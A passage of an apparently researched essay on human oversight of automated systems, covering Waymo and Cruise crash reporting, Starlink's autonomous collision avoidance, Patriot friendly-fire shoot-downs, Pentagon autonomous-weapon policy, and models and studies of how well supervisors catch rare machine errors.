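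A 90% difference is too large to be explained by minor flaws in the benchmark. But the crash record doesn't cover most of the failures described here. By Waymo's account, the school-bus fault and the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions. The 127 million miles also include little freeway driving. NHTSA put Waymo's total at 100 million miles in July 2025, growing by about two million a week, so the fleet would have reached 127 million around October. Passengers could first ride on freeways late that year.

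Crashes also reach regulators faster than other failures. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened, and NHTSA opened an inquiry five days later. When a car passes a school bus and hits nobody, NHTSA receives no crash report, and in 2025 the agency first acted on such a case because of a news story.

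### Cruise and the missing part of the video

A crash report is useful only if it is complete. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise met California's DMV the next day. The department later said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, but Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play it all, that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24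 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report.

The omission would have led reviewers to examine the wrong decision. In the first part of the video, another driver causes a collision that the Cruise car had little chance of avoiding, so a reviewer might reasonably have concluded that the software needed no change. The fault that Cruise could fix came afterwards, when the software pulled the car over without detecting that someone was underneath it. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to correct this fault.

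Waymo is more open about its crashes. McNamara says that, unlike some competitors, it does not ask NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential. Outsiders also have evidence about its cars. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms, and a video of the Waymo trying to get past the highway patrol drew millions of views. No outsider has a comparable record of the questions that the cars send to remote staff. If an agent gives a wrong answer and nothing dramatic follows, the public will probably learn of the mistake only if Waymo finds it in its logs and chooses to report it.

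## Starlink: satellites that manoeuvre without human approval

Waymo's remote staff typically respond to a car within seconds, whereas satellite operators usually have hours or days to respond to a predicted close approach. SpaceX nevertheless lets its Starlink internet satellites avoid other objects without human approval. In a report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the satellites, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds across a fleet of roughly 10,000.

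SpaceX could afford the roughly 48 analysts needed to study each manoeuvre for 20 minutes, but they would spend most of their time on encounters that other operators ignore. Starlink satellites manoeuvre in response to far smaller risks than is usual, so the number of manoeuvres that keeps people out of the decision is partly SpaceX's choice.

### From tracking data to a burn

Operators upload their satellites' predicted trajectories to the US Space Force, which compares them with its catalogue of tracked objects every eight hours. When another object is due to pass through a set volume around a satellite, the operator receives a *conjunction data message*. It gives both objects' predicted positions at their closest approach and the uncertainty in each.

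*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, describes how Starlink satellites used these messages in 2023. The search volume is large, so the messages also cover objects that a satellite would meet only if it changed course. About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours. If it is drifting out of its assigned slot, it plans a short thruster burn to return. It then checks the planned path against the messages, and if the collision risk is too high, it tries other paths until one passes. Only the collision avoidance software may change the part of the plan that covers the next 12 hours. The satellite sends the result to the ground, and SpaceX shares the new trajectory so that others can check theirs against it.

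Another satellite can change course during the eight hours between checks. SpaceX has since added a tracking system that spots passing objects with the fleet's star trackers, the cameras satellites use to work out their orientation, and delivers new warnings within minutes. According to SatNews (2026), SpaceX opened the service to other operators free of charge in August 2026.

Better tracking still leaves some uncertainty, so the software calculates a probability of collision. In a simplified form,

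$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where *d* is the predicted miss distance, *R* is the two objects' combined radius, and σ is the uncertainty in their relative position, which this version treats as equal in all directions. Suppose that *R* is 10 metres and the prediction is a miss by 1 kilometre. Starlink satellites move when the probability exceeds 0.3 in a million.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision, per million | Does the satellite move? |
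|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.005 | No |
| 1 km | 30 | Yes |
| 5 km | 2 | Yes |
| 20 km | 0.1 | No |

When the data are good, the satellite can stay on course because the objects will almost certainly miss. As the data get worse, the calculated probability of collision first rises, because a collision becomes harder to rule out, and then falls, because the other object could be almost anywhere. Analysts call this fall *dilution*. At 20 kilometres of uncertainty, the satellite does not manoeuvre, although nobody knows whether it is in danger.

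### What the threshold achieves

The common industry benchmark is 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, so an operator that used it would not have moved in any of those four cases. SpaceX now uses a threshold more than 300 times lower, down from the 1 in 100,000 given in Space Explored's *SpaceX reaffirms importance of space sustainability for Starlink and other satellites* (2022). The threshold is SpaceX's main form of advance control, much as the penalties are in ACAS X, and by lowering it a few engineers changed the behaviour of the whole fleet.

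If every manoeuvre had been triggered exactly at the threshold, the expected number of collisions avoided in the six months would be

$$207{,}152 \times 3\times10^{-7} \approx 0.06$$

At that rate, the manoeuvres would prevent about one collision every eight years.

The true figure is probably higher, because the threshold is the minimum and some encounters are far more dangerous. A single encounter with a 1% chance of collision adds as much to the total as 33,000 encounters at the threshold. A few manoeuvres may therefore provide most of the benefit, but SpaceX doesn't publish the probabilities needed to check this. The figure could also be too high, because SpaceX's additional criteria based on miss distance may have triggered some manoeuvres at lower probabilities, and the estimates themselves may be wrong. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, calls them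 highly inaccurate because nobody can predict how space weather will change the drag on satellites. He told Pultarova (2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*) that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and wasting fuel.

Moving early can still be sensible because it takes so little fuel. A push of 1 centimetre per second along the orbit shifts a satellite by about 170 metres per orbit, or 1.3 kilometres after 12 hours. If the satellite waited until one orbit before the encounter, it would need a push more than seven times as strong to move as far. Waiting for better data would therefore avoid many unnecessary burns but make the necessary ones use more fuel. The debris from a collision could also threaten the rest of the fleet. An unnecessary manoeuvre, unlike unnecessary braking in a car, rarely endangers anyone directly, and its main risk is surprising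 another operator.

Some collision risk remains even when every manoeuvre is executed perfectly. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre reduces the probability of collision to about one in a million, and that SpaceX could reach a million manoeuvres by June 2027. At that point the expected number of collisions would be one, with a 63% chance of at least one. Lewis's figure is probably too pessimistic for recent manoeuvres, because one in a million is higher than the risk that now triggers a manoeuvre. If SpaceX reduced the risk of every encounter to its own threshold, a million encounters would lead to an expected 0.3 collisions. That is still a substantial risk, and it excludes encounters that were already below the threshold.

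### Analysts who decide case by case

At many other organisations, crossing the threshold prompts an analyst to study how the predictions have changed, weigh the fuel use and the interruption to the mission, and decide whether to move the satellite. *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, by Ravi, Frueh and colleagues, surveyed five organisations that work this way, including the European Space Agency (ESA) and the German and Korean space agencies. Each had between two and seven analysts, and three had someone on call around the clock. The organisations decided 12 to 48 hours before the closest approach.

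Ravi and colleagues then gave six of these analysts the same 30 events. One analyst ordered a single manoeuvre, and the others ordered 5, 9, 11, 14 and 17. One pair agreed on only 37% of the events.

Part of the difference was policy, since the analyst who ordered one manoeuvre used a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and the others used 1 in 10,000. But the others still ordered between 5 and 17 manoeuvres. Some analysts moved the satellite when the risk suddenly jumped, while others thought the jump meant the data were unreliable and waited. The researchers chose events close to the usual threshold, so routine cases would show more agreement. Nobody knows which decisions were right, because the events were adapted from real ones and had no true outcome.

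The researchers also trained a neural network on simulated encounters with known outcomes. On 1,600 new ones, it was right 88% of the time, while sets of rules that imitated the six analysts were right 60 to 69% of the time. The comparison is unfair to the analysts because the researchers derived the rules from just 30 decisions per analyst, while the network trained on 6,400 encounters like those in the test. The network's errors imply that it would order a manoeuvre in about 18% of harmless encounters. Half of the simulated encounters ended in collisions, but if only one real encounter in 10,000 did, the network would order about 1,900 manoeuvres for each collision it prevented.

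The comparison weakens the case for human approval as a safeguard. If an analyst must approve manoeuvres, the decision depends on that analyst's tolerance for risk, which may differ greatly from a colleague's. A fixed threshold may be badly chosen, but it gives the same result for identical encounters, and reviewers can see what to change.

Most of the organisations wanted automation soon, though some of the analysts expected people to supervise it for the foreseeable future because mistakes have such serious consequences. But supervision adds delay. *A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy* describes an on-board system that Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues designed for ESA. They considered letting the satellite plan a manoeuvre that staff could then cancel, but left this option out because waiting for staff and a radio link would take nearly as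 long as doing everything on the ground.

### When two operators meet

The path of debris doesn't depend on what the satellite does, but another working satellite may also move. In late 2025 a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from a satellite whose operator did not share its trajectory. Five hours before the closest approach, the other satellite changed course, cutting the expected distance to about 60 metres. According to Starlink's *Stargaze*, the new tracking system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour.

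SpaceX says the avoidance manoeuvre might have failed if it had required human approval. The argument is weak for this encounter alone, because about four hours remained and an engineer on duty could have approved a burn in minutes. It is stronger for the whole fleet, because the engineer would have had to pick out this encounter from more than a thousand others that day. The greater danger was that the other operator had not announced anything.

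In its FCC report, SpaceX complains that many operators provide neither trajectories nor contact details, and names Chinese and Russian operators in particular. Some of the trajectories that are shared are physically implausible. After each launch, there is also a gap of a day to several weeks between the end of the required launch checks and the new satellites' appearance in the catalogue.

This gap may explain a dispute from December 2025. IBTimes UK's *Starlink Executive Says China's Satellite Launch Lacked 'Coordination,' Risking Everyone in Space* reports that Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice-president, said a newly launched satellite had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite and that nobody had coordinated the deployment. heise online's *Dangerously Close* reports that the Chinese launch company, CAS Space, denied responsibility and said it had followed the required launch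 procedure. Both could be right, because a company can follow all the launch rules and still release satellites that nobody has checked for close approaches to those already in orbit.

The near miss that critics of automation cite most often involved a Starlink satellite and one belonging to OneWeb, a rival internet company. In spring 2021, the US Space Force warned that the two had a 1.3% chance of colliding. In its letter to the FCC, SpaceX (2021) says that OneWeb needed more time to plan a manoeuvre and did not want to wait for better data, so it asked SpaceX to switch off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance to prevent it from moving unexpectedly. SpaceX did so. By the time OneWeb's satellite moved, the probability had already fallen below the level at which operators normally act, and SpaceNews reports that the two passed 1,120 metres apart.

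OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, gave a different account, claiming that Starlink's engineers had said they could do nothing to avoid a collision. SpaceX disputes this. McLaughlin also told reporters that an automated system is not enough if the other operator "won't understand what yours is trying to do", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX ‘close call’ crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious*. That point stands even if SpaceX is right about everything else, since the two companies could coordinate safely only after a person had switched the automation off.

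Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, uses the incident to argue for new rules. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires consultation before activities that could harmfully interfere with those of others. Ormsbee argues that this is impossible when satellites make "split-second decisions", and proposes instant consultation between machines. The OneWeb encounter doesn't support his premise, because the companies had time to hold at least two calls and exchange plans. His proposal makes more sense as a way to handle large numbers of encounters, since two companies can't discuss hundreds a day by phone.

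### Shrinking the machine's authority, or agreeing on faster rules

Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, objects to using a probability threshold to decide whether a satellite manoeuvres. A probability describes what might happen, whereas a manoeuvre uses fuel, interrupts service and makes other operators' forecasts out of date. Two encounters with the same probability may call for different responses if one involves old data or a crewed spacecraft. Oktenli would therefore treat assessing the evidence, choosing a response and deciding which responses the machine may start by itself as three separate steps.

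He doesn't want people to approve every manoeuvre. Small, reversible corrections could have permission in advance, while large or ambiguous ones would need stronger evidence or a person's approval. His main proposal is to reduce the satellite's authority as the data get older, the models give conflicting results or communication with the other operator fails. The satellite could still request new observations or carry out the safest response that people had already approved for such conditions.

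In the surprise encounter of late 2025, this proposal would have reduced the machine's authority just when the Starlink satellite needed to move, because the other satellite was manoeuvring, its operator had shared nothing, and the earlier forecast had become useless. Oktenli's exception solves this problem if people have approved an ordinary avoidance burn in advance, but then the proposal changes little for Starlink.

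It would be more useful for encounters in which dilution keeps the satellite from manoeuvring. With a simple threshold, the software already manoeuvres less as the data worsen, but it doesn't tell anyone. If it alerted an engineer whenever the uncertainty was too large for the collision probability to be informative, the engineer could request better tracking or order a precautionary manoeuvre. If there were one such alert for every hundred manoeuvres, staff would have about 11 cases a day, few enough to study properly.

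Limiting one satellite's authority to manoeuvre doesn't provide it with the other satellite's plans. Hejduk and colleagues point out that when two automated fleets can change their plans at short notice, each may move to avoid the other and cause the collision. TCAS prevents this by coordinating the two aircraft to move in opposite directions, but satellites have no universal equivalent.

Some pairs of operators have made their own rules. SpaceX agreed to make all the avoidance manoeuvres between its satellites and NASA's, while NASA promised to announce its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and then stick to them. When other companies' satellites pass through Starlink's altitudes, those companies usually take responsibility early on, and SpaceX keeps the right to act closer to the encounter. This gives both operators a chance to reduce the risk even if they disagree about how much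 is acceptable. SpaceX also gives crewed space stations the right of way. Its *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022) sets a keep-out zone extending 5 kilometres above and below a station, 40 kilometres to each side, and 1,000 kilometres ahead and behind. A few months earlier, China had complained to the United Nations that its station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites.

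Private agreements become unmanageable as the number of fleets grows, which is the best argument for a uniform rule that software can apply immediately. Someone would have to decide how that rule divides the burden of manoeuvring. NASA's *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* simulated several right-of-way rules and found that the choice affects both efficiency and how the burden is shared among operators. Making the lighter satellite move, for example, spread the work more fairly. Oktenli opposes a single worldwide threshold but wants operators to use common terms for who has accepted responsibility and until when. A uniform rule about who moves is compatible with his position, since operators could still use different risk thresholds.

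### What outsiders can check

SpaceX reports to the FCC twice a year under commitments it made when it obtained its licences. Few other operators have to publish anything similar. The earliest count below comes from SpaceNews, the next two from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), and the fourth from Pultarova.

| Six months to the end of | Avoidance manoeuvres |
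|---|---|
| May 2021 | More than 2,000 |
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The count nearly tripled between November 2024 and May 2025, which is too abrupt for growth in traffic alone to explain. SpaceX probably tightened its criteria, so the table is a poor measure of danger.

More usefully, the latest report also names the ten objects that Starlink satellites avoided most often. All ten are satellites rather than debris, and together they account for 13,541 manoeuvres, or 6.5% of the total. A regulator could start by asking their operators for better trajectories.

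The report also lists 22 encounters in which a Starlink satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. SpaceX attributes 12 to poor radar tracking, five to the gap after launches (three of them to the CAS Space launch), three to an outage of the website that distributes the warnings, and two to other operators' missing or inaccurate trajectories. It attributes none to its own software. The report doesn't give miss distances or collision probabilities for these encounters, so readers can't tell how dangerous they were.

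The FCC also asked how many close approaches SpaceX had identified, and how many of them led to action. SpaceX reports the number of manoeuvres but not the number of close approaches, so its figures leave out every case in which the software took no action. A reviewer would need those cases to find dilution or a badly chosen threshold.

National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) argues that auditors of satellites must rely on remote analysis and operators' own statements, because nobody can inspect the hardware. This is a smaller obstacle for collision avoidance, because independent trackers can measure how closely two satellites passed. LeoLabs did this in the OneWeb case, and its estimate was within 50 metres of the Space Force's. The article also says that people cannot easily update such systems after launch, but SpaceX has changed its threshold for a fleet already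 in orbit. Outsiders lack the satellites' records of the data used, the collision probability calculated and the alternatives rejected. SpaceX could publish a sample of those records, which would not require access to the hardware.

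## Air defence: seconds to veto a weapon

Air defence weapons work much like collision avoidance systems. A radar detects a fast-approaching object, software estimates what it is and where it is heading, and the response has to come before the object arrives. The main difference is that the weapon responds by destroying the object. A false activation can therefore kill the crew of a friendly jet mistaken for an enemy missile, whereas a car that brakes for a shadow usually hurts nobody.

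This changes how sure an operator should be before acting. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the harm if nobody acts against a real threat, and *C* the harm of acting against a false one. Acting does less expected harm than doing nothing when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If an unnecessary climb does a thousandth as much harm as a midair collision, a pilot should climb whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 0.1%. If shooting down a friendly jet is as bad as letting a missile through, a crew should fire only when the object is more likely than not to be a missile. The formula leaves out the option of waiting for better information, an option that mattered a great deal in 2003.

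Many air defence systems have two modes. In one, the operator is in the loop and must approve each launch. In the other, the operator is on the loop and the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless the operator stops it, which is attractive when many missiles arrive at once. In both modes, the operator usually sees a symbol chosen by the software rather than the object. Approving a launch may therefore involve little more judgement than declining to veto one.

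### The Tornado and the Hornet

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

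The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were meant to cover types from all over the world, and were so broad that a jet starting its descent to land also met them.

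The battery received no reply from the Tornado because of two separate failures. The aircraft's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery's equipment did not have that code loaded. The crew's check was also weaker than it looked, because the computer had already used the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

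They had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see who was flying where across the wider area.

The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, nearly five times as long as the FAA's 12.5-second estimate for a pilot to see and avoid another aircraft. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007) gives less than 10 seconds for the same decision in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on how well the Army had fitted the weapon to its operators. The two estimates may start from different moments. The board's seems better supported, because it had the aircraft's data recorder and witness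 statements, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, shot down in April after Patriot classified it as a ballistic missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake. More people were involved than in the Tornado case, but extra people help only if they have independent information or will question what they are shown.

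Patriot rarely shot down friendly aircraft, but they made up a large share of its targets because there were few real missiles to engage. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, yet by Hawley's count friendly aircraft were two of the 11 targets that American batteries engaged. The other nine were ballistic missiles. The only "anti-radiation missile" that these batteries engaged was in fact the Tornado, so in this war operators had very little reason to trust that symbol. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have made up only 0.2% of the targets. The Defense Science Board similarly says that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the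 software, suits heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

### Blame, repairs and recurrence

The official accounts emphasise different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules and not been negligent, and nobody faced discipline. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The British account is more useful for preventing another shoot-down, because a transponder will eventually fail on some other aircraft.

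The changes proposed or made covered both the aircraft and the Patriot system. The commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry wanted every aircraft's transponder checked after take-off and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of transponder failure. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that the service added satellite radio links between Patriot battalions and higher headquarters, and improved the software that identifies and classifies aircraft. The Defense Science Board also called for operators to have more control over the system's major actions.

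Training was harder to fix. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley found that tests before the war had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures never took this into account. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, and nobody tested whether they could.

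The Army then tested new Patriot software intended to correct many of the problems from Iraq, together with a new command centre that might take over the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's control van. Hawley, whose team helped evaluate the test, reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still too frequent. He explains that such findings could go uncorrected because the Army required managers to produce a plan for fixing faulty equipment, but evaluators who found poor training could only report it to the commands responsible, without being able to require a plan. Hawley did see improvements under way, including training that required crews to think through unfamiliar situations instead of repeating drills.

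Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet and the other narrowly missed a second, but nobody died, as Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos*. The strike group had been under continuous threat from Houthi missiles and drones, but officials considered the shoot-down preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

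The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its strike group, poor cohesion within the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up when a colleague seems about to make a mistake. Seck adds that equipment failures contributed. The Navy's findings don't establish that automation caused the error, so the case is weak evidence against automatic modes. It is better evidence that having several people present doesn't guarantee that anyone will challenge a decision to fire.

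### When the operator's control means little

Bode and Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that human control over air defence has become meaningless in some situations. They catalogued 28 systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly military aircraft. They mean "meaningless" in two senses. In a single engagement, the system may be too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate. Over decades, designers have also automated one task after another, so operators have moved from controlling the weapon to supervising it and have less and less to decide. Bode and Watts describe the operator's remaining role as minimal but impossibly complex. Attention tends to decline in such a role, as it does among drivers who supervise automated cars.

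In their view, being able to stop an attack is not enough. Operators must also understand how the system chooses its targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's judgement instead of trusting it too much.

Of all this, the crew that shot down the Tornado had only the power not to fire. Nobody had taught them about the misclassification problem, they couldn't see the wider air picture, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. However, if the board's estimate of a minute is right, the case supports Bode and Watts on information and training more than on speed. With a working data link and some practice in recognising false alarms, the crew might well have held fire in the time they had.

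Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, so their study can't show how often human control is meaningless. The nine successful Patriot engagements don't refute their argument, because a crew that fires whenever the system recommends it will be right whenever the recommendation is right, whether or not anybody exercised judgement.

A defender of these systems could reply that the important judgements come earlier, when commanders choose which zone to protect, which mode to use and when crews may fire. The RAF board's account of the Tornado's loss strongly supports this reply. The board thought that the software's criteria should have been tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, and that routes planned around the Patriots' positions might have taken the Tornado elsewhere. Either change might have saved the aircraft without asking more of the Patriot crew. Bode and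 Watts regard the interaction between operator and machine, rather than decisions during research and development, as the decisive element of control, and they seem to underrate control exercised in advance.

But commanders also need to know where the system goes wrong. In 2003, people had chosen classification criteria to cover threats worldwide, and rules of engagement that let a crew fire on the resulting classification. The evidence of misclassification had not reached the users. Making the judgement earlier gives people more time to think, but they still lack any facts the developers haven't passed on. Operators also still need good training if the plan relies on them to catch the software's mistakes.

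### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

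Such a weapon must keep each engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to easily understand its controls, see its status, and switch functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them.

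Weapons supervised by an operator are exempt from this senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target objects rather than people. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive also permitted such weapons for local defence. The 2023 version extends the provision to networked defence, in which the weapon can be away from the base it protects. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and controls.

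Urgency is a good reason not to require approval of every shot, but a poor reason to skip a review that would take place long before any attack. In 2003, Patriot software classified two occupied aircraft as missiles. This is a reason to doubt an argument the Pentagon could make, that defensive weapons have narrower tasks and that its ordinary approval process is enough. Restricting a weapon to material targets protects people only if the weapon can identify its targets correctly. Human Rights Watch wants transparent reviews and limits on waivers.

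The policy may soon change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine to envision systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon insisted that a person remains in the loop for critical operational decisions. According to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a version of the story on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, a presidential memorandum that month gave the department 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement for the directive since.

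### What carries over to collision avoidance

The advice to give operators more control does not apply to TCAS. Pilots must obey its advisories at once, much as the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. But an unnecessary climb usually does little harm, and the other aircraft's crew also want to avoid a collision. An air defence crew may face an enemy who is trying to look harmless, so tighter criteria that protect friendly aircraft can also let the enemy through.

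TCAS and Patriot are more alike in their problems with missing information. An aircraft whose transponder fails disappears from TCAS, whereas Patriot was more likely to classify it as an enemy. Designers of both systems have to decide what the system should do when an aircraft doesn't reply, and the people relying on it need to know what they decided. Patriot crews did not know that the software tended to misclassify aircraft, just as most of the PSA pilots questioned after the Washington collision did not know the altitude below which TCAS stops giving instructions.

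Reviewers also have far less evidence about air defence. The European study of pilots' responses to TCAS drew on more than nine million flight hours in one year, while American Patriot batteries fired at 11 targets in the 2003 campaign. Reviewers therefore depend heavily on peacetime tests. Hawley warns that if the crews in a test are badly trained, nobody can tell whether the results reflect the weapon or its operators.

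## What live supervision and later review can each catch

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to recognise a rare mistake by their software. The RAF's investigators had much more time, but they could no longer save the aircraft. Whether people do more good as live supervisors or as later reviewers depends largely on how often the machine makes errors and how often it repeats the same one. Two simple models illustrate this.

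### When a supervisor does more good than harm

Suppose a machine makes each decision wrongly with probability *p*. When it is wrong, a supervisor catches the error in time with probability *q*. When it is right, the supervisor wrongly overrides it with probability *f*. A missed error costs *L* and a wrong override costs *c*. On average, the supervisor prevents a loss of *pqL* per decision and causes a loss of (1 − *p*)*fc*, so supervision helps only if

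$$pqL > (1-p)fc$$

If a machine errs once in a million decisions and its supervisor catches half of those errors, the supervisor prevents about one error in every two million decisions. If a wrong override causes the same loss as a machine error, one wrong override in those two million decisions cancels the benefit. The rate at which the supervisor wrongly overrides correct decisions, *f*, must therefore stay below about one in two million for supervision to reduce losses.

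| Machine's error rate (*p*) | Highest useful *f* if *L* = *c* | Highest useful *f* if *L* = 1,000*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 198 | No limit |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2,000 |

The right-hand column fits a driver who supervises a car, because braking unnecessarily usually does little harm. The left-hand column better fits a pilot, who may fly into the other aircraft after wrongly overriding a TCAS advisory.

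These limits are also easier or harder to meet depending on what counts as a decision. If a supervising driver decides once a second whether to intervene, two million decisions take 556 hours, or about a year of driving 90 minutes a day. One wrong override a year is a realistic target. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each of two million separate cases would work full-time for about three years to catch one error, and would have to make no wrong overrides in that time.

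### Why rare errors are hard to catch

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers live oversight potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still act before a decision takes effect. But its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a person does not by itself improve the outcome. In its model, the person must catch enough errors without overriding too many correct decisions.

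These two requirements conflict. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as *signal detection*, or picking out a faint signal from noise. The supervisor intervenes when the evidence of an error passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both *q* and *f*. To catch more errors without more wrong overrides, the supervisor needs better information or greater skill. Gaube and colleagues add that the perceived costs of errors and interventions affect how people interpret the evidence. An employer who reprimands staff for every unnecessary stop can therefore expect them to miss more real errors.

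People also raise their threshold for reporting errors when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people searched images for a target. Making the target rarer raised the share they missed from 10% to 30–40% and typically reduced false alarms. The searchers could still tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the same thing happens to radiologists, airport baggage screeners and drivers looking for hazards.

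The higher threshold is partly sensible, since in the model *f* must also be lower when errors are rare. But it can leave the supervisor contributing very little. An observer might miss 10% of errors and wrongly object to 10% of correct decisions. If the evidence follows the bell curves of standard signal detection theory, and the machine errs once in a million decisions with equal losses, this observer would break even only with a threshold so high that they caught about one error in 24,000. Nobody knows whether real evidence follows those curves so far from the average, so the exact figure means little. In practice, supervisors of a very reliable machine are useful mainly against errors that almost nobody could mistake for correct decisions, such as a car heading for a pedestrian in plain view.

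Errors can be hard to see even when they are common and the supervisor has plenty of time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors, which makes *q* about 0.4. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed.

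An obvious failure made the participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden error. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. Two-thirds of the experiment's tasks contained an error, so people supervising a reliable system would be reminded to be careful far less often.

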